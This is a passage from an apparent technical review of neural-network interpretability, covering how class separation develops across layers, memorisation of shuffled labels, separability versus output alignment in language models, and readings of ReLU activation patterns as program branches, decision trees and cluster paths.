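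Majhi's shuffled-label network showed that a network can also separate classes that have no meaning. In a 2019 experiment, Waagen and colleagues traced this to particular layers. They shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, so that each class was a random mix of cats, trucks, ships and the other categories. They then trained five small networks on the shuffled labels for 200 epochs. Each network had four convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 512 units and an output layer. They tracked class separation with the Henze-Penrose statistic H, which is near 0 for mixed classes and near 1 for separated ones.

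The convolutional layers left the training images mixed. The 512-unit layer raised the average H to about 0.24, and the output layer raised it to almost exactly 1. On held-out images, no layer raised H consistently. Waagen and colleagues conclude that the last two layers memorised the labels.

The jump in separation at the output layer depends on the choice of measure. Because the output layer is linear, flat boundaries must already divide the classes in the hidden layer before it. H was only 0.24 in that layer because neighbouring points still often had different labels. With a linear probe, the separation would have appeared in the hidden layer instead of at the output.

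Networks trained on the true labels had a milder form of the same problem. H rose going into the output layer by 0.15 to 0.29 on training images, but only by 0.06 to 0.12 on held-out images. In each of the five networks, the rise on held-out images was about 40% of the rise on training images.

Separation alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything about what the images in a class have in common, because training rewards separating the training images by label, whatever the labels are. A network that has learned what cats look like and one that has memorised arbitrary labels can both classify their training images perfectly.

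Testing on held-out images rules out pure memorisation, but a network can still separate those images for a poor reason. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) studied which classes a network confuses at different layers. Their ResNet-50 often confused maples with oaks, and they noticed that the data set mostly shows maples in autumn colours and oaks in green. When they recoloured the leaves in a maple picture that the network had labelled as an oak, the network classified it correctly. Recolouring oaks consistently lowered the network's probability for "oak". They edited only ten images, but the example shows how leaf colour can separate two kinds of tree on new images from the same collection. The separation would probably be worse on photographs taken in another season.

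### Using separation to detect memorisation

If memorising networks can separate their training data perfectly, detecting them requires measuring something other than that separation. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, examine individual connections. When unit j feeds into unit i, the connection's contribution is its weight times unit j's activation, w_ij·a_j. They call a connection with a large enough contribution a significant path. For each class, they record how often each connection is significant, then compare these frequencies between classes using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

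In the image classifier InceptionV3, the average divergence between classes was 0.0081 before training, 0.0115 after training on shuffled ImageNet labels, and 0.3650 after training on the true labels. By this measure, the memorising network was close to the untrained one. Khaitan and Banerjee tried three other measures, based on average contributions, output probabilities and distances between activations. None distinguished the networks consistently, and some gave the memorising network the higher separation. On ImageNet-R, a set of stylised pictures of ImageNet classes, the normally trained network's divergence dropped to 0.0635.

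The gap between 0.0115 and 0.3650 is large, but it may add little to what test accuracy shows. The comparison appears to use test images grouped by their true classes. Training on shuffled labels doesn't teach a network to separate those classes, so its accuracy on them would be close to chance anyway. The measure would be more useful if it could detect memorisation from the training images alone.

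The word "path" also needs care here. With n inputs to a layer, the printed rule counts a connection as significant if

|w_ij·a_j| > n · Σ_k w_ik·a_k.

The sum on the right is the total input to unit i, excluding its bias. If this total is negative, every connection into the unit passes the test, while almost none pass if it is well above zero. The rule as printed therefore mostly records the sign of each unit's total, which is close to recording whether a ReLU unit would be on or off. On that reading, the result suggests that the on/off frequencies of units differ more between classes after training on true labels, but it doesn't show that an input follows a connected route through several layers.

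A second claim doesn't match the reported numbers. Khaitan and Banerjee write that the patterns become more uniform within each class during normal training, which they measure as a fall in entropy, but their table for InceptionV3 shows entropy rising from 0.0426 to 0.2993.

### Separable before usable in language models

In an image classifier, training shapes the output layer to fit the classes. A language model's output layer instead has to score every possible next word, so the model could give the wrong answer even if its representations separated two classes perfectly.

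*Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) studies how class separation changes across layers during in-context learning. The prompt contains a few labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. The model computes its answer from h, the representation of the prompt's last token (a word or piece of text). It scores each possible answer v by the product E_v·h, where E_v is the output vector for that answer. The choice between two labels A and B therefore depends on where h lies along the direction E_A − E_B.

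Suppose h is (1, 0) for every positive review and (−1, 0) for every negative one. The classes are perfectly separable, but if E_A − E_B points along (0, 1), the two labels always get equal scores and the model can't choose correctly between them. The classes would also need to differ along E_A − E_B, a property Yang and colleagues call alignment.

They prove that the model's accuracy on two labels can't exceed the best accuracy of any flat boundary through the origin of the last layer's representation space. This is because whenever the model answers correctly, the last layer's representation h lies on the correct side of the boundary that E_A − E_B defines. Accuracy reaches the limit if E_A − E_B points in the best separating direction and no other word outscores both labels. The theorem makes no assumption about how the model was trained, but it covers only single-token answers.

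They then measured both properties at every layer in seven Llama and Gemma models, on six text classification data sets. They measured separability by the held-out accuracy of a linear probe. In Llama2-70B, separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off. Alignment stayed low at first and rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers. On film reviews, the main directions of variation at layer 20 corresponded to irrelevant words, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most probable word. Alignment therefore began about a quarter of the way through the model's 80 layers. In the last few layers, the share of correct answers readable with the output vectors fell slightly.

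Removing the labelled examples from the prompt barely changed separability, but it lowered accuracy by about 80 percentage points. Without the examples, the model still separated positive from negative reviews but didn't answer with the right labels. Increasing the number of examples from 4 to 24 improved alignment and left separability almost unchanged.

Yang and colleagues also disabled some of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Disabling the heads that most strongly copy labels from the examples reduced accuracy from 80.57% to 2.50% but left separability largely intact. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads reduced accuracy only to 79.13%. A high probe score in the middle of a language model therefore doesn't show that the model will use the distinction the probe detects.

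Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026, *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*) repeated the measurements on the 32-layer Llama-3-8B with three data sets. Separability again came before alignment, but alignment sharpened only in the final layers. The depth at which the alignment phase starts therefore seems to vary between models.

### Where separation stalls or falls

Class separation levels off in language models, and image models also have exceptions to the steady rise. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) examined a vision transformer, an image model that uses attention instead of convolutional filters. It scored 96.0% on CIFAR-10. They represented 200 test images as points in each layer's representation space, then connected points at increasing distances to see when the classes merged into one group. The classes merged quickly at layer 9 but stayed apart over a wider range of distances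 at layer 11.

This suggests that much of the separation appears in the last few layers. However, the method merges two classes as soon as a single chain of nearby points connects them, even if a flat boundary could divide them well. A linear probe might have separated the classes well at layer 9.

Fröhlich and colleagues used linear probes and repeated the measurement throughout training. In the ResNet-50, separability increased steadily, as Alain and Bengio had found in earlier convolutional networks. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the early layers first gained separability and then lost some of it, while the later layers kept improving. The same happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers, and on a second data set with 200 classes.

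The final network's early layers separated the classes less well than they had earlier in training, so good performance doesn't require every layer to separate the classes as much as it can. This fall over training doesn't mean that separability fell from one layer to the next. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that it may have happened because transformers have to learn to look at nearby parts of an image, which convolutional networks do by design.

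Separation can also fall between operations within a single layer. In the networks that Waagen and colleagues trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the ReLU after the fourth convolution lowered the average H in all five cases, by 0.02 to 0.13 on training images. The next operation, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, then raised it. The researchers tested only for significant increases, so their tests don't show how reliable the drops are.

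### What has been proved

The earlier point that affine maps can't improve linear separability has a short proof. Suppose that a flat boundary u·z + b = 0 separates two classes after the affine map z = Ah + c. Substituting for z gives

(Aᵀu)·h + (u·c + b) = 0,

which is a flat boundary that separates the same classes before the map, so they were already separable. The proof needs no assumptions about the data or the weights. It applies directly to real networks, where convolutions, averaging and batch normalisation (once training is over) are all affine.

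ReLU can make inseparable classes separable by folding the space, as in the XOR network, but it can also destroy separability by sending different values, such as −1 and −2, to zero. Theorems show that wide enough layers with random weights make classes separable with high probability, provided the classes are some distance apart. Wei and colleagues cite two works on this, *The separation capacity of random neural networks* and *Randomly initialized one-layer neural networks make data linearly separable*. These results explain why untrained networks can score well on linear probes, but not what training adds.

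Zarka, Guth and Mallat, in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2021), prove something about class means. They use the Fisher ratio, Tr(Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B), which rises as the means move apart relative to the scatter within classes. Their layer first projects the input onto a tight frame. This is a set of directions for which the squared projections always add up to a fixed multiple of the input's squared length. Each direction w also appears with its opposite, −w. A ReLU without a bias then produces two numbers for each pair:

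ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(−w·x).

Suppose a layer has two units, ReLU(w·x) and ReLU(−w·x), for each w in a basis of the input space. The difference between the two units is w·x, so the layer keeps all the information in the input. Their sum is |w·x|, which no linear layer can compute. If two classes have the same mean but differ in the average of |w·x|, their means differ after the ReLU, and the Fisher ratio rises. For example, if the XOR inputs are shifted so that their overall mean is zero, and w = (1, 1), then w·x is −1 and 1 for the two points in class 0, and 0 for both points in class 1. The class means of w·x are both zero, but the means of |w·x| are 1 and 0.

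The weights of an ordinary trained network don't come in opposite pairs, and its units usually have biases. Zarka, Guth and Mallat built an image classifier that fits the theory, with fixed filters for this step and learned filters to reduce the scatter within classes. It matched the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The mechanism is therefore a plausible explanation for part of what image classifiers do, although an ordinary network could reach the same accuracy differently.

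The theorem closest to the law of equi-separation concerns deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights and no activation functions. Wang and colleagues use the trace ratio, which they call C. Under their assumptions, each layer multiplies C by roughly

ε²/n^(1/L),

where n is the number of training examples per class, L is the number of layers, and ε is the factor by which each layer scales the directions that don't matter for the labels. The formula has a fairly simple explanation. Each layer multiplies the scatter in the irrelevant directions by ε², because scatter is a squared quantity. To fit the labels, the whole network has to amplify the scatter between classes by a factor of about n, and the layers share this equally, so each contributes n^(1/L).

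This is consistent with the result about affine maps because the classes are separable from the start. Wang and colleagues assume that the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, and that the examples are nearly at right angles to each other. A flat boundary can then separate the classes however the examples are labelled, as with probes on very wide layers. The theorem therefore also applies to meaningless classes, which fits the result that networks can compress those too. CIFAR-10 has far too few dimensions to meet the first assumption, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

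The remaining assumptions are that the trained weights fit the training labels exactly with the smallest possible overall map, that neighbouring layers have nearly balanced weights, and that each layer scales the irrelevant directions by almost the same ε. Wang and colleagues' proof that training leads to such weights covers only exactly orthogonal inputs, infinitely small training steps and a particular starting point.

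Even this special case doesn't cover their main demonstration. The theorem requires the imbalance between the last two layers to be below 0.045, even with only two classes. In the special case, the imbalance is ξ²√(d − K), where ξ is the scale of the starting weights, d the width of the network and K the number of classes. Their demonstration used ξ = 0.3, which puts the imbalance above 0.15. C still fell almost exactly as the formula predicts, so the pattern seems to hold beyond the conditions the proof covers. It also held approximately in linear networks with ordinary starting weights and real images, and C declined similarly in ReLU networks.

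They prove less about how the class means spread apart, which they measure as 1 minus the largest cosine between any two class means. The theorem gives a lower bound on this measure that rises by the same amount at each layer, but the measure itself could rise unevenly or even fall while staying above the bound. The bound also becomes negative, and therefore uninformative, well before the inputs' departure from orthogonality reaches the maximum the theorem allows.

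### Layers as steps along a continuous route

These results all treat depth as progress towards separating the classes. Lange, Kwok and colleagues develop that idea in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (2023). They treat each layer's representation of a whole set of inputs as a single point in a space where two layers are close together if they arrange the inputs in similar ways. The layers, taken in order, form a path through this space. Lange and colleagues compute the path's step lengths and angles, as well as the shortest route between two points in the space. They apply these tools to two families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG, trained on CIFAR-10.

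One working hypothesis is that each layer reduces the distance to the desired output. The law of equi-separation is a stricter version, in which the remaining distance is log D and shrinks by the same amount at every layer. Whether a network moves directly towards its goal depends on how one measures distance. A linear probe can show large steps in the early layers of a ReLU network, while a measure of scatter can show them in the later layers.

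A route of this kind is very different from a program path. The five-line program from earlier takes different paths on the inputs 3 and −3. In the view of Lange and colleagues, the network has one route for the entire set of inputs, with no tests or alternative branches. The space is continuous in that one can draw a line from one layer's point to the next, although the network computes only the points. Two cat pictures that switch on different units at every layer both contribute to the same route, and the route doesn't show which units each picture switched on.

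## What is proved about on/off patterns as branches

Lange and colleagues describe a route that is the same for every input, whereas a network's activation pattern can be read as a path that depends on the input. An exact result supports this reading for plain ReLU networks. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to one affine map. The proof takes only a few lines, but researchers disagree about how much follows from it.

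### One pattern, one affine map

Number the hidden layers 1 to L. Let W_l and b_l be the weights and biases of layer l, let h_l be its representation, and let h₀ be the input x. For a given input, let D_l be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer l that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by D_l has the same effect as applying ReLU to that input, so

h_l = D_l (W_l h_{l−1} + b_l).

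Substituting each layer into the next gives the network's output:

f(x) = A·x + c

A = W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ D₁ W₁

c = b_{L+1} + Σ_l W_{L+1} D_L W_L ⋯ W_{l+1} D_l b_l,

where W_{L+1} and b_{L+1} belong to the output layer. The weights are fixed after training, so A and c depend on the input only through the 0s and 1s in the D matrices. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, derive this formula and call each pair of A and c a local linear model.

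One can also freeze one pattern and run other inputs through the frozen network. *Deep ReLU Programming* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2021) shows that the frozen network agrees with the original on every input that has that pattern. On other inputs the two can differ. The paper also covers units whose ReLU receives exactly zero. Counting such a unit as on or off doesn't change the output, because zero times one and zero times zero are both zero.

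The branch conditions are linear too. A first-layer unit is on when w·x + b is above zero, so the border between on and off is a hyperplane in the input space. A later unit's condition is also linear in x, but its coefficients depend on which earlier units are on. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the border of such a unit a bent hyperplane. It is flat within each region that the earlier layers create, and it can bend only where it meets the border of an earlier unit.

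This closely matches symbolic execution. The inequalities are the path formula, and the affine expression for each unit's value is the store. In an ordinary program, the inputs that follow a given path can form a set of any shape, but the inputs that share an activation pattern always form a convex set, meaning that if two inputs share a pattern, so does every input on the straight line between them. Within such a set, the network can divide two classes only with a flat boundary in the input space.

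Some on/off patterns never occur. In an example from Hinz and van de Geer, two first-layer units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and a third unit is on if the sum of their outputs exceeds 1. If the first two are off, the sum is 0 and the third can't be on, so the network has seven regions instead of eight. Sudjianto and colleagues built a network with six hidden units in two layers, which could form 64 patterns, but only 22 occurred. Programs also have impossible paths, because an earlier branch can rule out a later one.

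Two different patterns can also give the same map. For example, if every unit in some layer is off, the output is constant regardless of which earlier units are on. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions, where all inputs have the same pattern, from larger regions where all inputs have the same map, which need not be convex. For almost all weights, though, most activation regions have different maps, and the numbers of the two kinds of region are very similar.

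### The XOR network as an if/else program

The XOR network computes h1 − 2·h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Both units depend only on the sum of the inputs, so the whole network is equivalent to this program:

```
s = x1 + x2
if s <= 0:       # both units off
    return 0
elif s <= 1:     # h1 on, h2 off
    return s
else:            # both units on
    return 2 - s
```

The last line follows from the general formula. With both units on, D is the identity matrix, so A = (1, −2)·[1 1; 1 1] = (−1, −1) and c = (1, −2)·(0, −1) = 2, which gives 2 − x1 − x2. The fourth pattern, with h1 off and h2 on, cannot occur because it would require both s ≤ 0 and s > 1.

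The network accepts any pair of numbers, not just 0s and 1s, and assigns class 1 when the output is above 0.5. Inputs with s = 0.1 and s = 0.9 both follow the middle branch, but their outputs are 0.1 and 0.9, so they get different classes. Inputs with s = 0.99 and s = 1.01 follow different branches, but both produce an output of 0.99, so they get the same class. A shared path is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a shared class.

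This mismatch between paths and classes doesn't show up on the four standard XOR inputs. Both units are off for (0,0), only h1 is on for (0,1) and (1,0), and both are on for (1,1), so the pattern predicts the class perfectly on these points. The class changes between them, at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, while the path changes at s = 0 and s = 1. A test set that omits the inputs in between can make paths look more closely tied to classes than they are.

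The same thing happens in larger networks. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proves that the class boundary of a two-class network consists of flat pieces, one inside each region that the boundary crosses. The theorem doesn't require the boundary to follow the borders between regions, but training may still bring them close together. When Humayun and colleagues trained a network to represent the surface of a three-dimensional rabbit, many units switched on or off close to that surface.

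Adding the final comparison, "is the output above 0.5?", as one more branch makes the path determine the class. The XOR program then has five paths, and all inputs that follow the same path get the same class. But the last entry of each path is the network's answer, so the match between path and class is guaranteed and provides no evidence about the hidden units.

### Converting networks into decision trees

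A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, and each result determines the next test. Each test is a node, and each end point, which gives the tree's output, is a leaf. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turns a ReLU network into such a tree. The tree tests whether each unit in the first layer is on, one unit at a time, with a yes branch and a no branch for each. Together, the results fix D₁, so the second layer's tests can be written directly in terms of the original input. The procedure repeats for every layer, and each leaf holds the affine map for its pattern. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree that produces exactly the same output for every input.

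The tree's depth equals the number of hidden units, and each unit can double the number of leaves. As Aytekin points out, a first layer of 64 units allows 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion.

Small networks can become quite readable, however. Aytekin trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute y = x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. The units were leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by 0.3 instead of setting them to zero, so the D matrices contain 1s and 0.3s. Four units give 16 leaves, but many are unreachable. For example, no input below −1.16 can fail a later test for being below 0.32. Removing such leaves left five, which amount to this program:

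```
if x < -1.16:     y = -3.67*x - 3.22
elif x < 0.11:    y = -1.00*x - 0.12
elif x < 0.32:    y =  2.37*x - 0.50
elif x < 1:       y =  0.55*x + 0.09
else:             y =  3.47*x - 2.83
```

These pieces show that the network didn't learn the symmetry of x², since those on the left don't mirror those on the right. The output is also about −0.23 at x = 0.11, although squares are never negative. The first and last pieces continue as straight lines forever, so the errors grow without limit outside the training range. The path reading gives a real explanation here, mostly because the network has only one input and five paths.

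*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, an algorithm that makes the conversion practical for larger networks. It first records which on/off patterns occur in a data set, then builds branches only for those patterns. The resulting trees matched their networks' performance on every data set tested.

| Data set | Hidden units | Nodes in the RENTT tree | Leaves if every pattern occurred |
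|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 8 + 4 | 39 | 4,096 |
| Iris flowers | 8 + 4 | 114 | 4,096 |
| Car evaluation | 8 + 4 | 398 | 4,096 |
| Forest cover type | 64 + 32 | 7,638,684 | about 8 × 10²⁸ |

The forest tree has about 13 nodes for each of the 581,012 examples in its data set, so it hardly summarizes how the network treats them. The absolute value function in the first row needs only one test, x < 0. The network learned the correct slopes, −1 and 1, but its tree still has 39 nodes because an exact conversion keeps the network's tests whether or not they affect the answer.

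In experiments on three data sets of 150 to 1,728 examples, RENTT's run time grew roughly as the number of hidden units to the power 1.3 to 1.5. The run time of an earlier exact algorithm, published in 2020, grew to about the power 19. Extrapolating from these results to 10,000 hidden units, Monke and colleagues estimate that RENTT would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while the older method would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. Because RENTT builds a branch for each pattern that occurs in the data, a large data set could make the tree much bigger, as the forest example suggests.

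The savings also weaken the equivalence, because a new input may produce an on/off pattern that the original data never did, and the tree then has no branch for it. Adding the branch on demand requires keeping the original network.

Even a complete tree of modest size can be hard to read, because each test combines all the input features. A node in the tree for the forest data can combine 54 measurements, such as elevation and soil type, into one inequality. Monke and colleagues consider such trees too complex to interpret directly. They use the leaves instead, multiplying each feature by its coefficient in A to get its exact contribution to the output. The path only selects the right affine map. They also report that some of their networks reduced to a linear model on the data. In those cases the path did not distinguish between inputs, and differences in output came only from the feature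 values.

### How many paths there are

One hidden layer of m units cuts an n-dimensional input space with m hyperplanes. If none of them are parallel or otherwise specially placed, the number of regions is

Σ_{i=0}^{n} C(m, i),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Two lines in a plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. The XOR network has only three because its two lines are parallel. When m is no larger than n, the sum equals 2^m, so every pattern occurs.

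Each further layer can cut the existing regions again. Hinz and van de Geer quote an upper bound that is the product of one such sum per layer, with n replaced by the smallest dimension the signal has passed through so far. For two inputs and three layers of 20 units, each sum is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, so the bound is 211³, or about 9.4 million. At a fixed width, the bound grows exponentially with depth.

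Networks in practice have far fewer regions than the upper bound allows. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks of various shapes on MNIST and counted the regions on planes through the input space, each containing the origin and two random training images. Before training, a network with N hidden units had about N²/2 regions per plane. For three layers of 20 units that is 1,800, roughly one five-thousandth of the upper bound. Over 20 epochs of training, the count fell slightly and then recovered.

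They also prove a bound for networks with random weights. Under conditions on the biases and on how steeply each unit's input can change, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)ⁿ/n!

when N is at least n. T is a constant that depends on those conditions, and the number of layers doesn't appear except through T. The reason is easiest to see with a single input. A network can have many more regions than units only if units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along the line. This requires a unit's input to swing back and forth across its threshold, which takes either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated ones. Random weights rarely produce them, and training doesn't seem to either. The theorem gives no guarantee that T stays small during training, so for trained networks the evidence is the experiments.

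Even "few" regions can be too many to list. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and a network with 10,000 hidden units, Hanin and Rolnick's estimate of Nⁿ/n! gives about 10¹²⁰⁵ regions in the whole input space. That is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰) conceivable patterns. Because listing them all is impossible, the exact methods of Humayun and colleagues work on two-dimensional slices. Their tool found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a one-layer network of 1,000 units. For VGG16, which has 138 million weights, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions.

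A list of paths this long explains nothing, which is a fair criticism of the path reading, but ordinary programs have the same problem. A loop that runs 64 times with one if-statement inside can have 2⁶⁴ paths, and programmers understand it by reading the loop rather than the list of paths. In both cases, tracing one input takes a single run. Unlike the loop, however, a trained network has no short text in which each test has a purpose, only its weights.

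Counting only the paths that real data follows shortens the list, since 60,000 images can follow at most 60,000 paths. But each image might then have a path of its own. Sudjianto and colleagues found many regions containing a single training example in networks with far more weights than they needed. A path that only one example follows can't show which examples the network treats alike, though it can still describe what the network did with that example.

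### Untrained networks have paths too

The exact correspondence holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it isn't evidence that a network has learned a sensible procedure. The number of regions also does little to distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Hanin and Rolnick found that the count after training was similar to its starting value, whether the network was trained on real labels or on corrupted or random data.

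Defenders of the path reading can accept this. A program made of random instructions also has branches, but they are not evidence that it does anything useful. Training can change which inputs share a path or have similar ones, and whether those inputs have something in common. Testing this requires the untrained network as a baseline. Unlike the correspondence between on/off patterns and branches, Black and colleagues' finding that inputs with similar patterns often have similar meanings is the right kind of evidence.

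The path may depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. *CantorNet* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and Moser, 2024) constructs two families of ReLU networks with identical class boundaries. The boundary is a jagged line made by applying the function max(−3x + 1, 0, 3x − 2) to its own output k times. One family repeats the same two small layers, with five units in total, for each step. The other assembles the shape from flat pieces and needs a number of units that grows as 2^k. For k = 10, the first has about 50 units, and the upper bound for the second is about 3,070.

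The two networks give every input the same class by very different paths. In the compact network, for inputs that avoid the middle third at each step, the on/off pattern corresponds one-to-one to the first k digits of x in base 3. The other network does not follow this step-by-step procedure.

This is expected of programs, since two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. So input-output testing cannot confirm a reading of the path. Confirming that a pattern represents the digits of x, or the presence of a wheel, requires looking inside the particular network.

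### Outputs that cannot jump

A program can return 0 for x = 0.999 and 100 for x = 1. A ReLU network can't jump like this, because its output is continuous. The formula shows why. Suppose an input crosses a border where a single unit switches on and all other units stay as they were. One entry of one D matrix changes from 0 to 1, and the output changes from f_old to

f_new(x) = f_old(x) + v·z(x),

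where z(x) is the value that the unit's ReLU receives and v is the effect of one unit of its activation on the output. At the border z(x) is zero, so the two maps agree there, and just beyond the border they differ only slightly. In the XOR network, h2 switches on at s = 1 and adds −2(s − 1) to the output, which turns s into 2 − s. Aytekin's five-piece program has the same property. At each of its four borders, the two neighbouring formulas agree to within 0.01, and the remaining difference is rounding.

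This makes the borders between paths look more like creases in a single surface than like decisions. In a wide network, one unit usually contributes little, so v tends to be small and neighbouring regions compute nearly the same map. Black and colleagues therefore expect nearby regions to have similar meanings. Sudjianto and colleagues use this similarity to simplify networks, merging neighbouring regions with similar coefficients. The merged model is easier to read but no longer exactly matches the original network.

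Continuity doesn't rule out the comparison with programs, though. The five-line program from the first section replaces x with −x when x is negative, and its two branches also meet at zero without a jump. The branch still matters because it reverses the slope. In the XOR network, the slope changes from 1 to −1 at s = 1, and without this change the network couldn't compute XOR. The network may also apply very different maps to two inputs whose patterns differ in a thousand units, even if each switch between them makes only a small difference.

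A network can use large weights to approximate a jump. The expression ReLU(1000t) − ReLU(1000t − 1) is 0 for negative t, 1 for t above 0.001, and rises steeply in between. A real jump requires an operation outside the ReLU network. In a classifier, that operation is choosing the highest-scoring class, so the predicted label can change abruptly while the scores change continuously.

Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks* gets true jumps another way, by using the slope of a ReLU network's output with respect to its input instead of the output itself. The slope is constant within each region and can jump at the borders. For the XOR network, the slope with respect to s is 0, then 1, then −1. The paper proves that these models are equivalent to decision trees with a constant answer at each leaf, and that M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves. Ordinary ReLU networks also correspond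 to trees, but their leaves contain affine maps, so part of the computation remains after the last branch.

### Units without a sharp switch

Many current networks, including most language models, use smooth functions such as GELU in place of ReLU, so their units are never simply on or off. Aytekin extends the tree conversion to smooth functions by treating them as having infinitely many linear pieces, which makes the tree infinitely wide, and concedes that this may not be useful. Approximating each function with a few straight pieces keeps the tree finite but makes it grow faster. Twelve units allow 4,096 patterns with two pieces per unit and almost 16.8 million with four.

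In 2018, Balestriero and Baraniuk proposed a softer version of the regions, in which an input can belong to several regions to different degrees. Black and colleagues cite it as a way to cover GELU and Swish. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of two maps, 0 and z. The soft version averages the two, giving z the weight 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and 0 the rest. The unit's output is then z/(1 + e^(−z)), the function called Swish or SiLU. As the weight responds more sharply to z, the unit gets closer to ReLU, and in the limit it becomes ReLU. GELU has the same form with a slightly different weight.

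For any single input, f(x) = A·x + c still gives the exact output, with each unit's weight replacing the 0s and 1s in the D matrices. The weights also still give something close to a path when most units are far from their thresholds. A unit's weight is 0.98 at z = 4, which is nearly on, but 0.62 at z = 0.5, which is between on and off.

With soft weights, there are no longer regions of inputs that share one map. The weights change with every small change in the input, so A and c do too, and in general no two inputs have exactly the same map. A is also no longer the slope of the output. In a ReLU network, A gives the exact effect of a small change to the input, as long as no unit switches. With soft weights, the same change also alters A, and the slope has to include both effects. An explanation that reads feature effects from A, as RENTT does, would then be wrong by an amount that depends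 on how quickly the weights change.

Attention raises a similar difficulty. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from different positions in the text, with positive weights that add up to 1. The averaging is linear if the weights are fixed at their values for a particular input, but the weights vary continuously with the input. A head that puts 99% of its weight on one position behaves almost like a branch that selects that position. If a head spreads its weight over fifty positions, no single choice describes what it did, and a discrete path would omit most of its computation.

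## Studies that turn activations into discrete paths

Even a small network can have too many on/off patterns to read, while smooth units and attention have no sharp patterns. Several studies therefore sort similar representations into groups and describe each input by the groups it falls into. The resulting paths are short, and many match classes or visible traits. Showing that the network itself works in such steps is harder, because the most common grouping method divides any set of points into groups.

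### Building a cluster path

*PathFinder* introduced cluster paths, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler added measures to score them and tried them on larger networks. Both start from a trained network and leave its weights alone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and record the activations at a few chosen layers.
2. At each of these layers, sort the activation vectors into K clusters with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until little changes.
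3. Number the centres and store them.
4. For any input, find the nearest centre at each chosen layer and list the numbers in order.

An input whose nearest centres in three successive layers are 2, 5 and 1 has the path 2→5→1. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so cluster 2 in one layer has no special connection to cluster 2 in the next.

k-means uses nothing but distances between vectors. Rotating a layer's whole representation space would therefore leave every cluster path unchanged, even though it would mix the units together and change which coordinates are positive. This is why cluster paths can't show whether individual units act as branches.

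*PathFinder*'s main example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Four paths cover 97.3% of the zeros. They start in four clusters, which correspond to four ways of writing a zero, and all pass through the same cluster in the next layer. A few images that the network labels as zeros pass instead through a cluster that mostly holds sixes.

Another of its examples, a recurrent network that reads a pen's movements step by step, resembles a program more closely. It applies the same weights at every step, so one set of clusters covers the whole sequence and an input can return to an earlier state, as in a program's loop. Early on, 2s, 3s and 7s share a cluster because all three have a rounded stroke at the top right. The 7s leave that cluster once the stroke runs far enough down, and the 3s later separate from the 2s.

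Kroeger and Bindschaedler score paths with four measures, including complexity and purity. Complexity is the number of possible paths. Purity is the share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their own path. If one path holds eight cats and two dogs and another holds 30 dogs, purity is (8 + 30)/40 = 0.95. Purity is automatically 1 if every input has its own path, so it means little without the number of paths.

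Faithfulness is how often the path predicts the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. To measure it, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, is trained on the paths of 80% of the inputs and tested on the rest. Path agreement is the share of layers at which an input and an altered copy of it fall into the same cluster, averaged over inputs. With four layers, a copy that changes cluster at one of them scores 0.75.

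### Coloured patches

Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested whether paths reveal what a network has learned by training one with a known flaw. They added a red patch to most cat images and a blue patch to most dog images, then trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs. It scored 96.5% on test images with the same patches but 54% when they randomised the colours, so it had learned the colours and almost nothing about the animals.

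They clustered four layers into 2, 2, 2 and 3 groups, which allows 24 paths. Three paths held 9,997 of 10,000 images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue, 2 red |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red, 5 others |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | many colours |

Purity was 0.96 with the normal patches and 0.54 with random ones, almost the same as the network's accuracy in each case. A path's purity equals the network's accuracy on that path if the network gives every input on it the same label and that label is usually right. The fall in purity therefore mostly reflects the fall in accuracy.

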